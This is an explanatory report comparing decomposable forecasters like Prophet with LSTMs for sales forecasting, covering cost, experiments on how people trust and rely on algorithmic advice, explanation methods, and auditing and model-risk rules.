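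For most companies, staff time probably costs more than computing. If an analyst costs $50 an hour, one hour of her time costs as much as 1,000 hours on a processor core, enough to fit Prophet to more than a million series. An LSTM that takes ten times as long to train therefore adds little to the total cost if it runs unattended. It becomes expensive if someone has to spend weeks choosing its settings and finding out why a run failed. Makridakis and colleagues describe building an accurate network as "more like an art" that depends on the forecaster's skill and experience, although forecasting is mostly automatic once the settings are fixed.

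### Whether cheaper forecasts lead to worse stock decisions

Most research on methods that need less computation has measured forecast errors, so its implications for stock are indirect. Petropoulos and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and Fotios Petropoulos on simple exponential smoothing, whose main setting is the weight given to the latest sales. Forecasts based on a quick, rough search for this weight showed no statistically significant difference in average accuracy from those based on a full search. Equally good forecasts should on average lead to equally good stock decisions, but neither that comparison nor the 2021 tests measured empty shelves or unsold goods.

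The range around a forecast matters more directly, because companies use it to set safety stock, the extra units they hold in case demand exceeds the forecast. The reduced version of ETS estimated these ranges at least as well as the larger versions. However, Zanotti found that on the daily Walmart series the ranges became steadily less accurate as models were retrained less often, though by no more than about 6%. The best retraining interval was around two weeks for the ranges and three to four weeks for the forecasts themselves. A company that uses a global model to set safety stock should therefore retrain it more often than one that needs only a single figure.

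A small gain in accuracy can be worth far more than the computing it requires. Suppose a company with 10,000 products holds $1 million of safety stock and spends 20% of that a year on storage and financing. In the standard formula, safety stock is proportional to the forecast error. If LightGBM lowered the error by 2.2% compared with ETS, as it did on the monthly series, the company would save about $4,400 a year. The extra computing for monthly forecasts would cost about $12. But the company would lose money if LightGBM required more than 88 extra hours of an analyst's time at $50 an hour.

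The gain may also not appear at the level of detail the company needs. The winning entry in the M5 competition, which also used LightGBM, beat exponential smoothing by 22.4% on average across levels ranging from single products to total sales, but by only 3.4% for individual products in individual shops, the level at which shops reorder stock. Petropoulos and colleagues tested a simplified copy of that entry over 13 test periods instead of one and found ETS slightly more accurate.

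Hu and colleagues estimate that Prophet's errors would cost Stuart about £1.5 million a year more than the plain LSTM's, enough to rent dozens of machines like Zanotti's all year. So choosing Prophet over the LSTM to save training time would have been a mistake.

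## Experiments on trust in forecasts

Pillai and Nazir say that people at the mattress brand found the LSTM's forecasts hard to trust, but their evidence comes from conversations. These show stated trust, which is what people say about a forecast. Experiments can also measure reliance, meaning how far people move their own estimates toward the forecast, and the accuracy of the final decision. These three measures can differ, because a planner may praise a forecast and then overwrite it, or follow one that is wrong.

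Researchers often measure reliance as the weight on advice. A person makes a first forecast, sees the model's forecast and then settles on a final one:

weight on advice = (final forecast − first forecast) / (model's forecast − first forecast)

If a planner expects to sell 800 units, sees a forecast of 1,000 and settles on 900, she has given the forecast a weight of 50%. A weight of zero means she ignored the forecast, and 100% means she adopted it.

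Stated trust is a poor substitute for this measure. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023), people forecast geopolitical events. They said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not predict whether or how they used the advice.

### After people see a model's mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies with 2,367 participants in total. In three of them, people used application data to predict how well business school students had done. In the other two, they predicted where American states ranked by number of airline passengers. In four of the studies, the researchers randomly assigned participants to first see the model's past forecasts with the true results, a person's forecasts with the results, both, or neither. Everyone then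 chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or on a person's, usually their own.

People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student forecasts and 90–97% larger in the airline passenger forecasts, so the model was always the better choice. But in all four studies, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was also true of participants who saw both sets of forecasts and could see that the model's were more accurate, as most of them did.

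Among people who saw both sets of forecasts, the effect size calculated from the test statistics was about 0.38 in the first student study and 0.23 in the last, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect relationship). It was only 0.12 and 0.15 for forecasts of airline passengers, where the model's lead was much larger.

Stated confidence followed a similar pattern. In the first study, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen its results and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing a person's larger mistakes significantly reduced confidence in that person in only one of the four studies. After seeing the model's results, participants were about equally confident in it and in the human forecaster, yet most bet on the human.

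These participants could not see how the model worked, but they were put off by seeing it make mistakes, which every sales forecasting model makes. Planners who turn against an LSTM after a bad quarter might also turn against Prophet. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test whether showing a model's workings would help. They suggest that it could make people more comfortable with the model or make its future mistakes more obvious.

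### When people prefer an algorithm

People sometimes rely more on advice from an algorithm than on advice from other people. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the estimate when it was attributed to the algorithm and 30% when it was attributed to other people, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. People also relied more on the algorithm when they forecast the popularity of songs and how attractive one person would find another. Researchers who were asked to predict the result of one experiment expected the opposite.

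The findings differ from those of the earlier studies partly because the algorithm was compared with different alternatives. Logg and colleagues compared it with advice from other people, and its advantage shrank when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as planners often do. Feedback also matters, since participants in the photograph experiment never saw the algorithm make a mistake. Even in the 2015 studies, people who had seen no results chose the model more often than the human.

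Trust may also depend on what is being forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Dilek Önkal, Paul Goodwin and others in which people forecasting share prices gave more weight to human than to statistical advice. People may expect an expert to know something about a share that its past prices do not show.

Planners may be less receptive to algorithmic advice than ordinary participants. In their last experiment, Logg and colleagues compared 301 members of the public with 70 national security professionals who make forecasts regularly. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice, and this made their forecasts less accurate.

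### Seeing the parts of a model

Unlike these experiments, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) varied whether people could see inside the model. In its four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression, which adds up the effects of an apartment's features much as a decomposable forecaster adds up trend and seasonality. For example, the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

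The researchers randomly chose whether participants saw these numbers or only the final prediction, and whether the model used two features or eight. All versions gave the same prediction for each apartment used to compare them, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model, not from differences in accuracy.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. Those who saw the two-feature model's numbers were clearly the best at guessing what it would predict. They were also slightly more confident in it than people who had the hidden eight-feature model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale (0.23 standard deviations), but they did not follow it more closely. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the American average, they found no significant difference in confidence or in how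 closely people followed the model.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people first priced every apartment on their own, so the researchers could calculate the weight on advice. That weight again did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. None of the three experiments showed that a simple, visible model increases reliance. They could have missed a small effect, because the researchers chose the size of the first sample to detect a difference of at least $50,000.

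People would have made better estimates if they had relied more on the model. In the first two experiments, people who had a model were more accurate on ordinary apartments than people without one, but less accurate than the model itself because they changed its predictions.

### Why a visible model can hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's parts helps people notice when it goes wrong. They showed participants an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added its usual amount for each bathroom, which made the price far too high. Participants who could see those amounts corrected the price less than participants who could not. The gap, calculated from the reported test statistics, was about 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

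The researchers considered two explanations. Seeing so many numbers may have distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. Participants had also guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who understood the model guessed high, which may have influenced the price they then gave.

The fourth experiment tested whether distraction or guessing the model's prediction beforehand made people correct a visible model less. Its 800 participants did not have to guess the prediction, and half of them saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see inside the model again corrected it less, by about 0.35 standard deviations. With the warning, people corrected both the visible and hidden models more, and the difference between the two was no longer significant. The results point to distraction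 as the main cause, since the difference appeared even when nobody had made a guess.

It may also help if people make their own forecast before seeing the model's. In the third experiment, where everyone did this, people with a visible model were no worse than the others at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that forecasting first made people look at each apartment more carefully.

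A planner could make a similar mistake with a plot of Prophet's components. Suppose the plot shows a sensible trend and the usual peak in November, but the company has just lost the customer that placed most of its November orders. She may check that the components look right and forget to consider whether this November will be different. A warning about the lost customer would help her, and it would be just as useful with an LSTM's forecast.

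The amount of detail also seems to matter. In the first two experiments, the visible model with eight features was the hardest of the four versions for participants to predict. They also strayed furthest from its predictions and made their largest errors with it. The researchers noticed this only after the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than their planned tests. Still, it suggests that a plot with trend, week and year may be easier to use than one with 16 more inputs, which the mattress brand's version of Prophet would require.

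Seeing inside a model still had benefits. In a pilot, people who saw the two-feature model seemed to learn how much it added for each bathroom and square foot, and to use those amounts in their own first guesses. A planner might similarly learn how much December normally adds to a forecast. The researchers could invent the misleading apartment only because they knew how much the model added for a bathroom. An analyst with enough time can likewise use a visible model to look for its weaknesses, even if a busy planner cannot.

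### An average against a neural network

The apartment experiments did not include a neural network. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency* (Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, 2021) reports the test closest to the choice between an LSTM and a decomposable model. The study grew out of a tool the researchers had built to help an equipment manufacturer stock spare parts. Planners in more than 80 of the manufacturer's country organizations used the tool and liked being able to see how it worked, but nobody knew whether the transparency made them follow it more.

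The researchers first surveyed 450 operations management students. About 94% wanted advice from an algorithm when making a managerial decision, and 95% wanted to know how the algorithm worked. The same class then chose which spare parts to stock under a weight limit. A simple method ranked the parts by value per unit of weight, and its advice was the best possible in these cases. Students who were told how the method worked followed its advice less often than those who were not.

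In the main experiment, online participants saw ten periods of sales for each of ten products and forecast demand for the next period. They then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. One group learned nothing about the algorithm, another read that it averaged the last ten periods, and a third read an explanation of a neural network, including the calculations. The algorithm's forecasts were identical in all three groups. The final error in the table is the average distance between participants' final forecasts and each product's true mean demand.

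| Result | No explanation | Average explained | Neural network explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 171 | 171 | 167 |
| Stated understanding, from 1 to 7 | 3.7 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| Weight on advice | 49% | 36% | 56% |
| Final error, in units | 111 | 135 | 107 |

People relied least on the average, although they understood it best. Compared with no explanation, explaining the average lowered the weight people gave to the advice by about half a standard deviation and raised the final error by 21%. Explaining the neural network raised the weight by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the small improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant.

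The likely reason is that the average disappointed people. Many rated it as too simple for the task, and each step from "appropriate" towards "too simple" on the seven-point scale went with a fall of about 15 percentage points in the weight they gave its advice. Participants who thought the method too complex did not rely on it less. Because participants chose these ratings themselves, the pattern does not prove that disappointment lowered reliance, but it fits the difference between the randomly assigned groups.

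Their low opinion of the average was wrong, because demand in the experiment varied randomly around a fixed level, with no trend or seasons, and the average is the best forecast for such a series. *Keep It Mystic?*, an earlier experiment by Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, had similarly found that explaining a simple but optimal forecasting method improved people's understanding of it but led them to value its advice less, use it less and forecast less accurately.

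*The risk of algorithm transparency* (Lehmann, Haubitz and colleagues, 2022), the published version of the study, added a second experiment with a different complex method and more information about the task. It concluded that people's reliance on a method depends on whether they consider it complex enough for the task, whatever the method is. A company that uses exponential smoothing might therefore do better to show planners how the method has performed against more complicated models than to explain only the formula.

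These results contradict the idea that people rely less on a forecast because a neural network made it, but they do not settle the choice between Prophet and an LSTM. The network was not an LSTM, and the average had no trend, seasons or holidays for people to check. Prophet has all three, so planners might not find it too simple. The participants also read a general explanation of the network, which would not show a planner why an LSTM predicted that sales would fall next March.

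Participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the advice, whichever explanation they read. The advice had an error of 66 units, and the best group's error was 61% higher, a difference of 41 units. The best and worst groups differed by 28 units, so in this task, getting people to use the forecast unchanged would have helped more than choosing the right explanation.

### Being able to change the forecast

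People are much more willing to use a model if they can change its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked participants to predict high school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, meaning the share of students who did worse. They told all participants that they had a model available and that its predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants did not see how the model weighted the information about each student.

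In the first study, with 288 participants in a university laboratory, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. Both of these groups predicted more accurately than the group that could not change the forecasts, because more of them used the model.

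The second study tested how much freedom people need, with 816 online participants.

| Largest change allowed | Share choosing the model | Average change made by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Letting people adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles had nearly the same effect as letting them adjust it by 10, even though 2 percentiles is tiny compared with the model's average error. People seem to want some control over the result but to care little about how much. They also want control over advice from other people. In a further experiment, the option to make small changes raised the share choosing another person's forecasts from 21% to 41%, and the share choosing an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

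A third study, with 818 participants, examined what happened after people had used the model and learned how large their errors were. Those who could adjust its forecasts in the first round were more satisfied with the process. For the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model without changes, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to accept its forecasts. Part of this difference may have arisen because the second group had made no forecasts of their own and so had not seen how inaccurate their own forecasts could be.

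In the second round, participants who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had smaller errors than those who could adjust them freely. People who chose limited adjustment missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as people who used the model unchanged (18.2). Those who chose to adjust freely missed by 20.3, and those who relied on their own judgment missed by 24.5.

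Seeing how a forecast was made and being able to change it are separate benefits. In the apartment experiments, everyone could set the final price, and showing people the model's parts did not make them follow it more. In the test-score experiments, no one saw the model, and the option of adjusting it raised the share who chose it by 21 to 44 percentage points. Control seems to do more than visibility to get people to use a model, though the two sets of experiments measured different things and neither varied control and visibility together.

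A company can provide this kind of control with any model, for example by letting planners move an LSTM's forecast by up to 5%. Prophet also lets an analyst change an assumption, such as the date when growth sped up, and see how the forecast changes. Neither Dietvorst and colleagues nor Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested the effect of changing assumptions, so the large effect of adjusting the output is no evidence for or against it.

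A tight limit on adjustments is a problem when a planner knows something important. If a customer responsible for a third of sales has left, a correction of 5% is far too small. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve accuracy in such cases. In the earlier experiment with Prophet's forecasts, people also corrected a forecast that was visibly too low.

However, planners may not reserve their large corrections for these cases. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes a bias in which people average their own forecast with the algorithm's, and use the same weights whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. Suppose a planner always weights the two forecasts equally, and the model predicts 1,000 units every month. In an ordinary month, she expects 900 for no particular reason and enters 950. In another month, she knows about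 an extra order for 400 units and expects 1,400, but enters 1,200. She should have used the model's forecast in the first month and her own in the second.

### From online participants to planners

Most of these participants were students or people doing short paid tasks online. Haubitz and colleagues' experiment took about ten minutes and paid $1.36 on average, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat fee that did not depend on accuracy. The participants had no inside knowledge and no colleagues to persuade, and a bad forecast did not leave them with unsold stock.

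A planner who uses the same model every month will see many of its mistakes, so the loss of confidence that Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 is probably at least as likely in a company as in the experiments. She will also see her own mistakes if the company records them, but in the experiments seeing their own mistakes was not enough to make people prefer the model. Planners will probably also want some control over the forecast, and they have more reason to than online participants because they must answer for it.

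The harm from explaining a simple method may fade with experience. Haubitz and colleagues revealed actual demand only at the end, so participants could not learn during the task that the average worked well. A planner who has used exponential smoothing for two years has seen its results and may no longer care how simple it is. A visible model may also become less distracting with practice, since participants in the apartment study had only about ten to twenty examples to get used to it. But planners who review hundreds of products in an afternoon have little time to notice that one of them is unusual.

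The experiments also did not test the use of components to settle arguments in planning meetings, which may be valuable even if seeing the components does not change how much any one person trusts the forecast. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that they did not study adoption, which here would mean whether managers approve a model in the first place. Managers could choose a model because they can see how it works, even if seeing this does not affect how much they later rely on it.

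A company could test at little cost how seeing a forecast's components affects its own planners. It could give all of them the same forecasts for six months, show the components to a randomly chosen half, and record every change they make and the resulting error. If it already has an LSTM, it could also tell some planners which model produced the forecasts. With only a few planners, it would have to switch each person between the two displays every month, because differences between individuals could easily be larger than the effect of the display.

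## What an auditor can check in each model

In the experiments, people who could see a model's parts did not follow its forecasts more closely. Reviewers have a different task, because they must check a forecast before approving it. The reviewer may be a finance director, a bank's validation team or an outside auditor, and will usually ask five questions.

| Question | Prophet | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
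| Why is the forecast 1,700? | The trend, seasonal and holiday effects add up to it | A second method has to divide it among the inputs |
| What changed since last month? | Subtract last month's components from this month's | Run last month's network on the new sales |
| Which assumption drives it? | Change a setting and refit | Change an input and rerun, or change a setting and retrain |
| Can someone reproduce it? | Yes, with the data, script and software version | Yes, if the company also saved the weights |
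| How wrong has it been? | Compare past forecasts with actual sales | Compare past forecasts with actual sales |

Suppose an LSTM predicted last month that Black Friday would bring 1,700 orders. The same network predicts 1,760 when given the latest sales, and 1,720 after retraining. The new sales raised the forecast by 60 orders, and retraining lowered it by 40. Part of the 40 may come from the random starting weights, and the analyst can find out how much by retraining several times.

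Prophet's assumptions are easier to find than an LSTM's. A reviewer can ask a sales director whether a market ceiling of 5,000 units is realistic, but the director will have no opinion on whether an LSTM should use 60 or 90 days of past data as input.

*Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* divides reproducibility into three requirements: the same data, the same computation and the same modeling decisions. When all three are fixed, Prophet's default fit gives the same forecast apart from tiny numerical differences. For an LSTM, the analyst also has to fix the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random values. Makridakis and colleagues called deep learning packages "challenging to replicate" in their 2022 study and published their own code.

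A reviewer can reproduce an LSTM's forecast without retraining it. A saved network gives the same output for the same input, apart from rounding and any random draws, such as DeepAR's simulated futures. With either an LSTM or a decomposable model, the reviewer will get a different result if nobody recorded which outliers the analyst deleted.

### Past errors

A rolling-origin evaluation uses only forecasts and actual sales, so an auditor can check past accuracy without inspecting the model. Forecasts the company saved at the time are better evidence than tests it ran later, because an analyst may have chosen the settings after seeing the results. The auditor should also calculate the seasonal naive forecast for the same dates.

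The auditor can check the ranges around the forecasts in the same way. If a company forecast the following month's value every month for a year, with an 80% range each time, about ten of the 12 actual values should fall within their ranges. If only five do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow. With correct ranges and independent errors, five or fewer would fall inside in about one year in 250.

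A model that has forecast well may not continue to do so, and inspecting it can reveal a fault before it causes an error. In a standard additive Prophet model, a promotion input has one effect, so an auditor can easily see if the model has learned that discounts reduce sales. An LSTM's response to a discount can depend on all its other inputs. The auditor can test it by switching the discount on and off in many months, but may still miss the conditions in which the network responds wrongly.

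### When the components are not reliable

Pillai and Nazir chose Prophet partly for its "clear separation of trend, seasonal, and holiday effects". Prophet's formula separates these effects, but the data do not always show how large each one is.

Suppose a company has three years of monthly sales and runs a Black Friday promotion every November. Sales in November are 300 units above the trend. A simplified model has one effect for November and another for the promotion. Because the two always occur together, the data determine only their sum, and the penalties determine the split. With the squared penalties that Prophet uses for seasonal and holiday effects, the result is:

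promotion effect = 300 × ν² / (σₛ² + ν²)

Here σₛ and ν are the scales of the seasonal and promotion priors, and a larger scale means a lighter penalty. Ignoring a very small reduction in the total, three choices of scale give these components:

| Scale of the promotion prior | November effect | Promotion effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the seasonal scale | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Equal to the seasonal scale | 150 | 150 | 300 |
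| Twice the seasonal scale | 60 | 240 | 300 |

All three versions fit past sales equally well and give the same forecast for next November, so testing them on past dates cannot show which is right. Their forecasts differ only if the company cancels the promotion, in which case sales would fall by 60 units according to one version and 240 according to another. A manager deciding whether to pay for the promotion needs to know how much it adds to sales, and the data cannot settle that.

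The trend can also absorb part of the seasonal pattern. In the forecast for the mattress brand's 10-inch model, the 55 changepoints were about 41 days apart, and the penalty on slope changes was a quarter of the default. The trend could therefore change slope about nine times a year, often enough to follow part of a yearly rise and fall.

Some of Pillai and Nazir's inputs duplicate parts of Prophet. They added an input that marks weekends, although the weekly curve can already give each day its own level. The data cannot determine how much of Saturday's extra sales belongs to each, so the split again depends on the penalties. Pillai and Nazir set the scale of the seasonal prior to 50 for the 10-inch mattress and 40 for the 12-inch one because those values gave the lowest forecast error. The two models could therefore divide identical weekend patterns differently between the weekly curve and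 the weekend input.

Lagged sales, which can absorb growth from the trend, also distort the weekly pattern. Suppose a shop sells 1,200 units every Saturday and 1,000 on every other day, and its model adds half of the sales from seven days earlier. On an ordinary day, that input contributes 500 units and the trend contributes the other 500. On a Saturday, the input contributes 600 and the trend 500, which leaves 100 for the weekly curve. Although the forecasts are correct, a planner who looks at the component plot would conclude that the shop sells half as much as it does and that Saturdays add 100 units instead of 200.

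Even a well-estimated component describes a pattern in past sales, not its cause. Pillai and Nazir attribute the effect of COVID-19 deaths to lockdowns, but the American government also sent households money during the pandemic, which could have raised mattress sales too. The coefficient for deaths cannot separate the two. To measure a promotion's effect, a company would have to vary it, for example by running it in only half its regions.

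A reviewer can test the components by refitting the model with different penalties or without the last few months of data. If the November effect changes from 240 to 60 while the forecast stays the same, she should not rely on that effect. Prophet can also estimate a range for each seasonal and holiday effect through full Bayesian sampling, which takes longer than the default fit. In the November example, the ranges for the two effects would be wide, but the range for their sum could be narrow.

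### Explaining an LSTM's forecast

An analyst can explain an LSTM's forecast post hoc, using a second method that assigns part of the forecast to each input. A common choice is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It applies a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players, adding the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averaging the change each one makes to the forecast.

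Suppose a network forecasts 1,000 orders with no information about the month or promotions. It forecasts 1,300 given only that the month is December, 1,200 given only that there is a promotion, and 1,700 given both. December adds 300 orders if it is included first and 500 if it is included second, so its score is the average, 400. The promotion adds 200 or 400, so its score is 300. The scores add up to the 700 orders above the starting forecast.

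Twenty-four inputs have almost 17 million combinations, so the software usually estimates the scores from a sample. It also has to fill in values for the inputs left out of each combination. If it draws yesterday's sales and the previous day's from different parts of the record, it may test the network on histories that would never occur, such as 50 orders one day and 1,000 the next.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan also introduced in 2017, uses the network's own formulas. The analyst picks a baseline input, such as average sales on every day, and changes it gradually into the real input. Each score is:

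score = (input − baseline) × average slope of the forecast along the way

An input's slope measures how much the forecast changes when that input rises by one unit. The inputs' scores add up to the difference between the real forecast and the baseline forecast, so they depend on the baseline. If the slope is always 2 and the input is 10, the score is 20 with a baseline of 0 but only 4 with a baseline of 8. Both scores are correct, but they measure the input's effect relative to different baselines, so a reviewer needs to know which baseline the analyst chose.

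A surrogate is a model that an analyst trains to imitate the network and that is easier to explain. Its explanation is useful only if the surrogate makes nearly the same forecasts as the network on new data. Even then, the two models can rely on different inputs, because some inputs, such as electricity use an hour ago and 24 hours ago, often rise and fall together.

### A surrogate that may not describe the network

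*AI-Based Demand Forecasting and Load Balancing for Optimising Energy use in Healthcare* (Rahimi and Patel, 2025) compares an LSTM, Prophet and ARIMA on a hospital's hourly electricity use. The LSTM had an average absolute error of 21.7, against 59.8 for Prophet and 87.7 for ARIMA. These errors may not be comparable, because the LSTM predicted one hour ahead from the previous 24 hours, while ARIMA predicted 48 hours ahead and Prophet 30 days.

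To explain the LSTM, Rahimi and Patel trained XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted decision trees, on the previous 24 hourly values and calculated SHAP scores for it. For ARIMA and Prophet, they used random forests as surrogates. These are the largest scores they report for the three models:

| Model explained | Surrogate | 1 hour earlier | 12 hours earlier | 24 hours earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
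| ARIMA | Random forest | 153.89 | 25.46 | 13.22 |
| Prophet | Random forest | 153.89 | 25.46 | 13.22 |
| LSTM | XGBoost | 163.85 | 30.04 | – |

The scores for ARIMA and Prophet are identical to two decimal places, although the two models made very different errors. Prophet received no past values as inputs, so electricity use one hour earlier cannot have been its most important input. A likely explanation is that both forests learned to predict actual electricity use instead of the models' forecasts. Rahimi and Patel describe the ARIMA forest this way at one point. If so, both sets of scores describe patterns in the hospital's data rather than how either model makes its forecasts.

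The same may be true of the LSTM's scores. They differ somewhat from the others, but XGBoost and a random forest can give different scores even when trained on the same data. Rahimi and Patel do not report how closely XGBoost matched the LSTM's forecasts, but they conclude from the scores that the LSTM uses a wider range of past hours than ARIMA and Prophet do.

They could have checked this on the LSTM itself by changing the value from 12 hours earlier, rerunning the network and recording how much the forecast changed. A reviewer can do the same with any network, without a surrogate model.

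### How faithful the explanations are

Researchers can measure whether an explanation is right only if they know which inputs matter. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) created artificial series in which they chose the important inputs themselves. They trained several types of network on these series, including LSTMs and transformers, and applied explanation methods including integrated gradients and versions of SHAP.

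In general, the methods did not reliably identify the important inputs at the right times. Ismail and colleagues found that the main problem was separating when something happened from which input it happened in. A method might find the right week but mark every input in that week as important. Scoring the time steps first and then the inputs within each step improved the results substantially.

With real data, nobody knows the correct explanation, so researchers test an explanation by changing the points it ranks highest and measuring how much worse the model performs. If the explanation is faithful, performance should drop more than when they change random points. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* (Schlegel et al., 2019) uses this test. In its preliminary experiments, SHAP worked fairly consistently across networks, while other methods depended more on the type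 of network.

Both studies tested networks that classify series rather than forecast sales, so they do not show how often an explanation would mislead a planner. They are still a reason to check an explanation before relying on it. A company can run the second kind of test on its own LSTM by replacing the past weeks that the explanation ranks highest with typical values, then doing the same with randomly chosen weeks. If the forecasts change equally in both cases, the ranking is of little use.

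### Neural networks with readable parts

Some networks produce separate components, so the analyst doesn't need to add an explanation afterwards. *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2020) presents a network in two versions. The generic version can combine any shapes it learns. In the interpretable version, one group of layers can produce only a smooth trend (a low-degree polynomial), and a second group can produce only sine and cosine waves. The forecast is the sum of the two groups' outputs.

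| Collection and error measure | Generic | Interpretable | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3, sMAPE | 12.47% | 12.43% | 12.37% |
| M4, sMAPE | 11.17% | 11.17% | 11.14% |
| Tourism, MAPE | 18.47% | 18.97% | 18.52% |

The restrictions barely reduced accuracy on M3 and M4, and reduced it by half a percentage point on the tourism data. On M3, the interpretable version was also more accurate than the 50 DeepAR networks of Makridakis and colleagues, which scored 12.71%. The N-BEATS results also combine many networks, but this does not make the forecast harder to read, because averaging several trends produces another trend.

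A planner can see the trend that N-BEATS forecasts but not why the network produced it. In Prophet, she can trace the final slope to a changepoint and correct its date, but in N-BEATS the slope comes from thousands of weights. The same movement can also appear in either the trend or the seasonal component, because over a few months a slow wave looks much like a bend in the trend.

NeuralProphet keeps Prophet's components and adds the effect of recent sales. Triebe and colleagues (2021), who introduced it, report that it improved accuracy over Prophet by 55–92% for short and medium horizons. They also found that it estimated the known components of artificial series at least as well as Prophet did. An analyst can read a coefficient for each past day if the effect of recent sales is modeled as linear, but not if the model uses hidden layers. In both cases, the recent-sales term can absorb part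 of the trend and weekly pattern, as in the shop example.

The Temporal Fusion Transformer (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2021) contains an LSTM and is partly readable, because an auditor can see the weight it calculates for each input, such as price or day of the week, and for each past date. On grocery sales in Ecuador, its error was 7% lower than that of the next best network and 38% lower than DeepAR's. When the researchers removed the part that calculates the input weights, the forecasts became less accurate on average.

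These weights show how strongly the network relies on an input, but not whether the input raised or lowered the forecast, or by how much. Different weights on past dates may also produce the same forecast. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace found that text classifiers could often make the same prediction with very different attention weights.

Companies can therefore use a neural network with visible components with little or no loss of accuracy, at least on these benchmarks. None of these models shows every step from past sales to forecast, but a component plot may be enough for a reviewer who mainly wants to know whether growth or Christmas explains a high figure.

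### What formal rules ask for

American guidance on model risk applies to banks, and auditing standards apply to financial statements. A forecast that a mattress brand uses only to reserve factory capacity falls outside both. It becomes relevant to an auditor if the company also uses it to decide how much of its unsold stock has lost value.

In April 2026, three American bank regulators replaced guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not binding, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. It covers statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it would apply to an LSTM that forecasts a bank's cash needs.

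The guidance treats complexity as a source of risk but does not forbid opaque models. It recommends closer review of models that matter more to the business. A bank can check whether a model's design is sound by examining the theory behind it, but the regulators accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in some cases. They also recommend comparing the model's output with what happened and monitoring the model while it is in use. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even if the bank never sees its code or training data, as could happen with a pretrained forecaster.

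In the bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, announced plans to ask for information about banks' use of AI. In November, it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, although it uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. According to the OCC, banks may classify risk by a system's possible consequences, its autonomy and the degree of human oversight, rather than by its technical sophistication.

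For companies listed in the United States, the relevant auditing standard is PCAOB's *AS 2501*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It gives auditors three ways to test an estimate, which they can combine:

- examine the company's method, data and significant assumptions
- make an independent estimate and compare the two
- compare the estimate with later events, such as actual sales after the end of the year

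An auditor can use the second and third approaches without seeing inside the model, but she still needs to understand how the company produced the estimate. If the company replaces Prophet with an LSTM, she has to find out why and judge whether the change is appropriate. For the most important estimates, she must also understand how managers tested the effect of changing their main assumptions. With an LSTM, managers can do this by changing planned prices or promotions and rerunning the model.

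Many other countries use ISA 540, an international standard. New Zealand's version, the XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 540 (Revised)* (2018), requires auditors to understand how managers choose and apply their models and to review how earlier estimates turned out. Auditors must not use hindsight to fault judgments that were reasonable at the time. For either type of model, they can use a record of past forecasts and errors as evidence in this review.

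The international standard does not ban opaque models either, but auditors find them hard to test. Accountancy Europe, which represents 49 professional bodies, rated understanding and testing complex models as a significant challenge in its response to the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 540 (Revised) Post-Implementation Survey* (2026). It rated reviewing the outcomes of earlier estimates as only a minor one. It also said that the "black box nature" of AI models makes it harder for auditors to be properly skeptical. These are one organization's opinions and do not measure audit quality.

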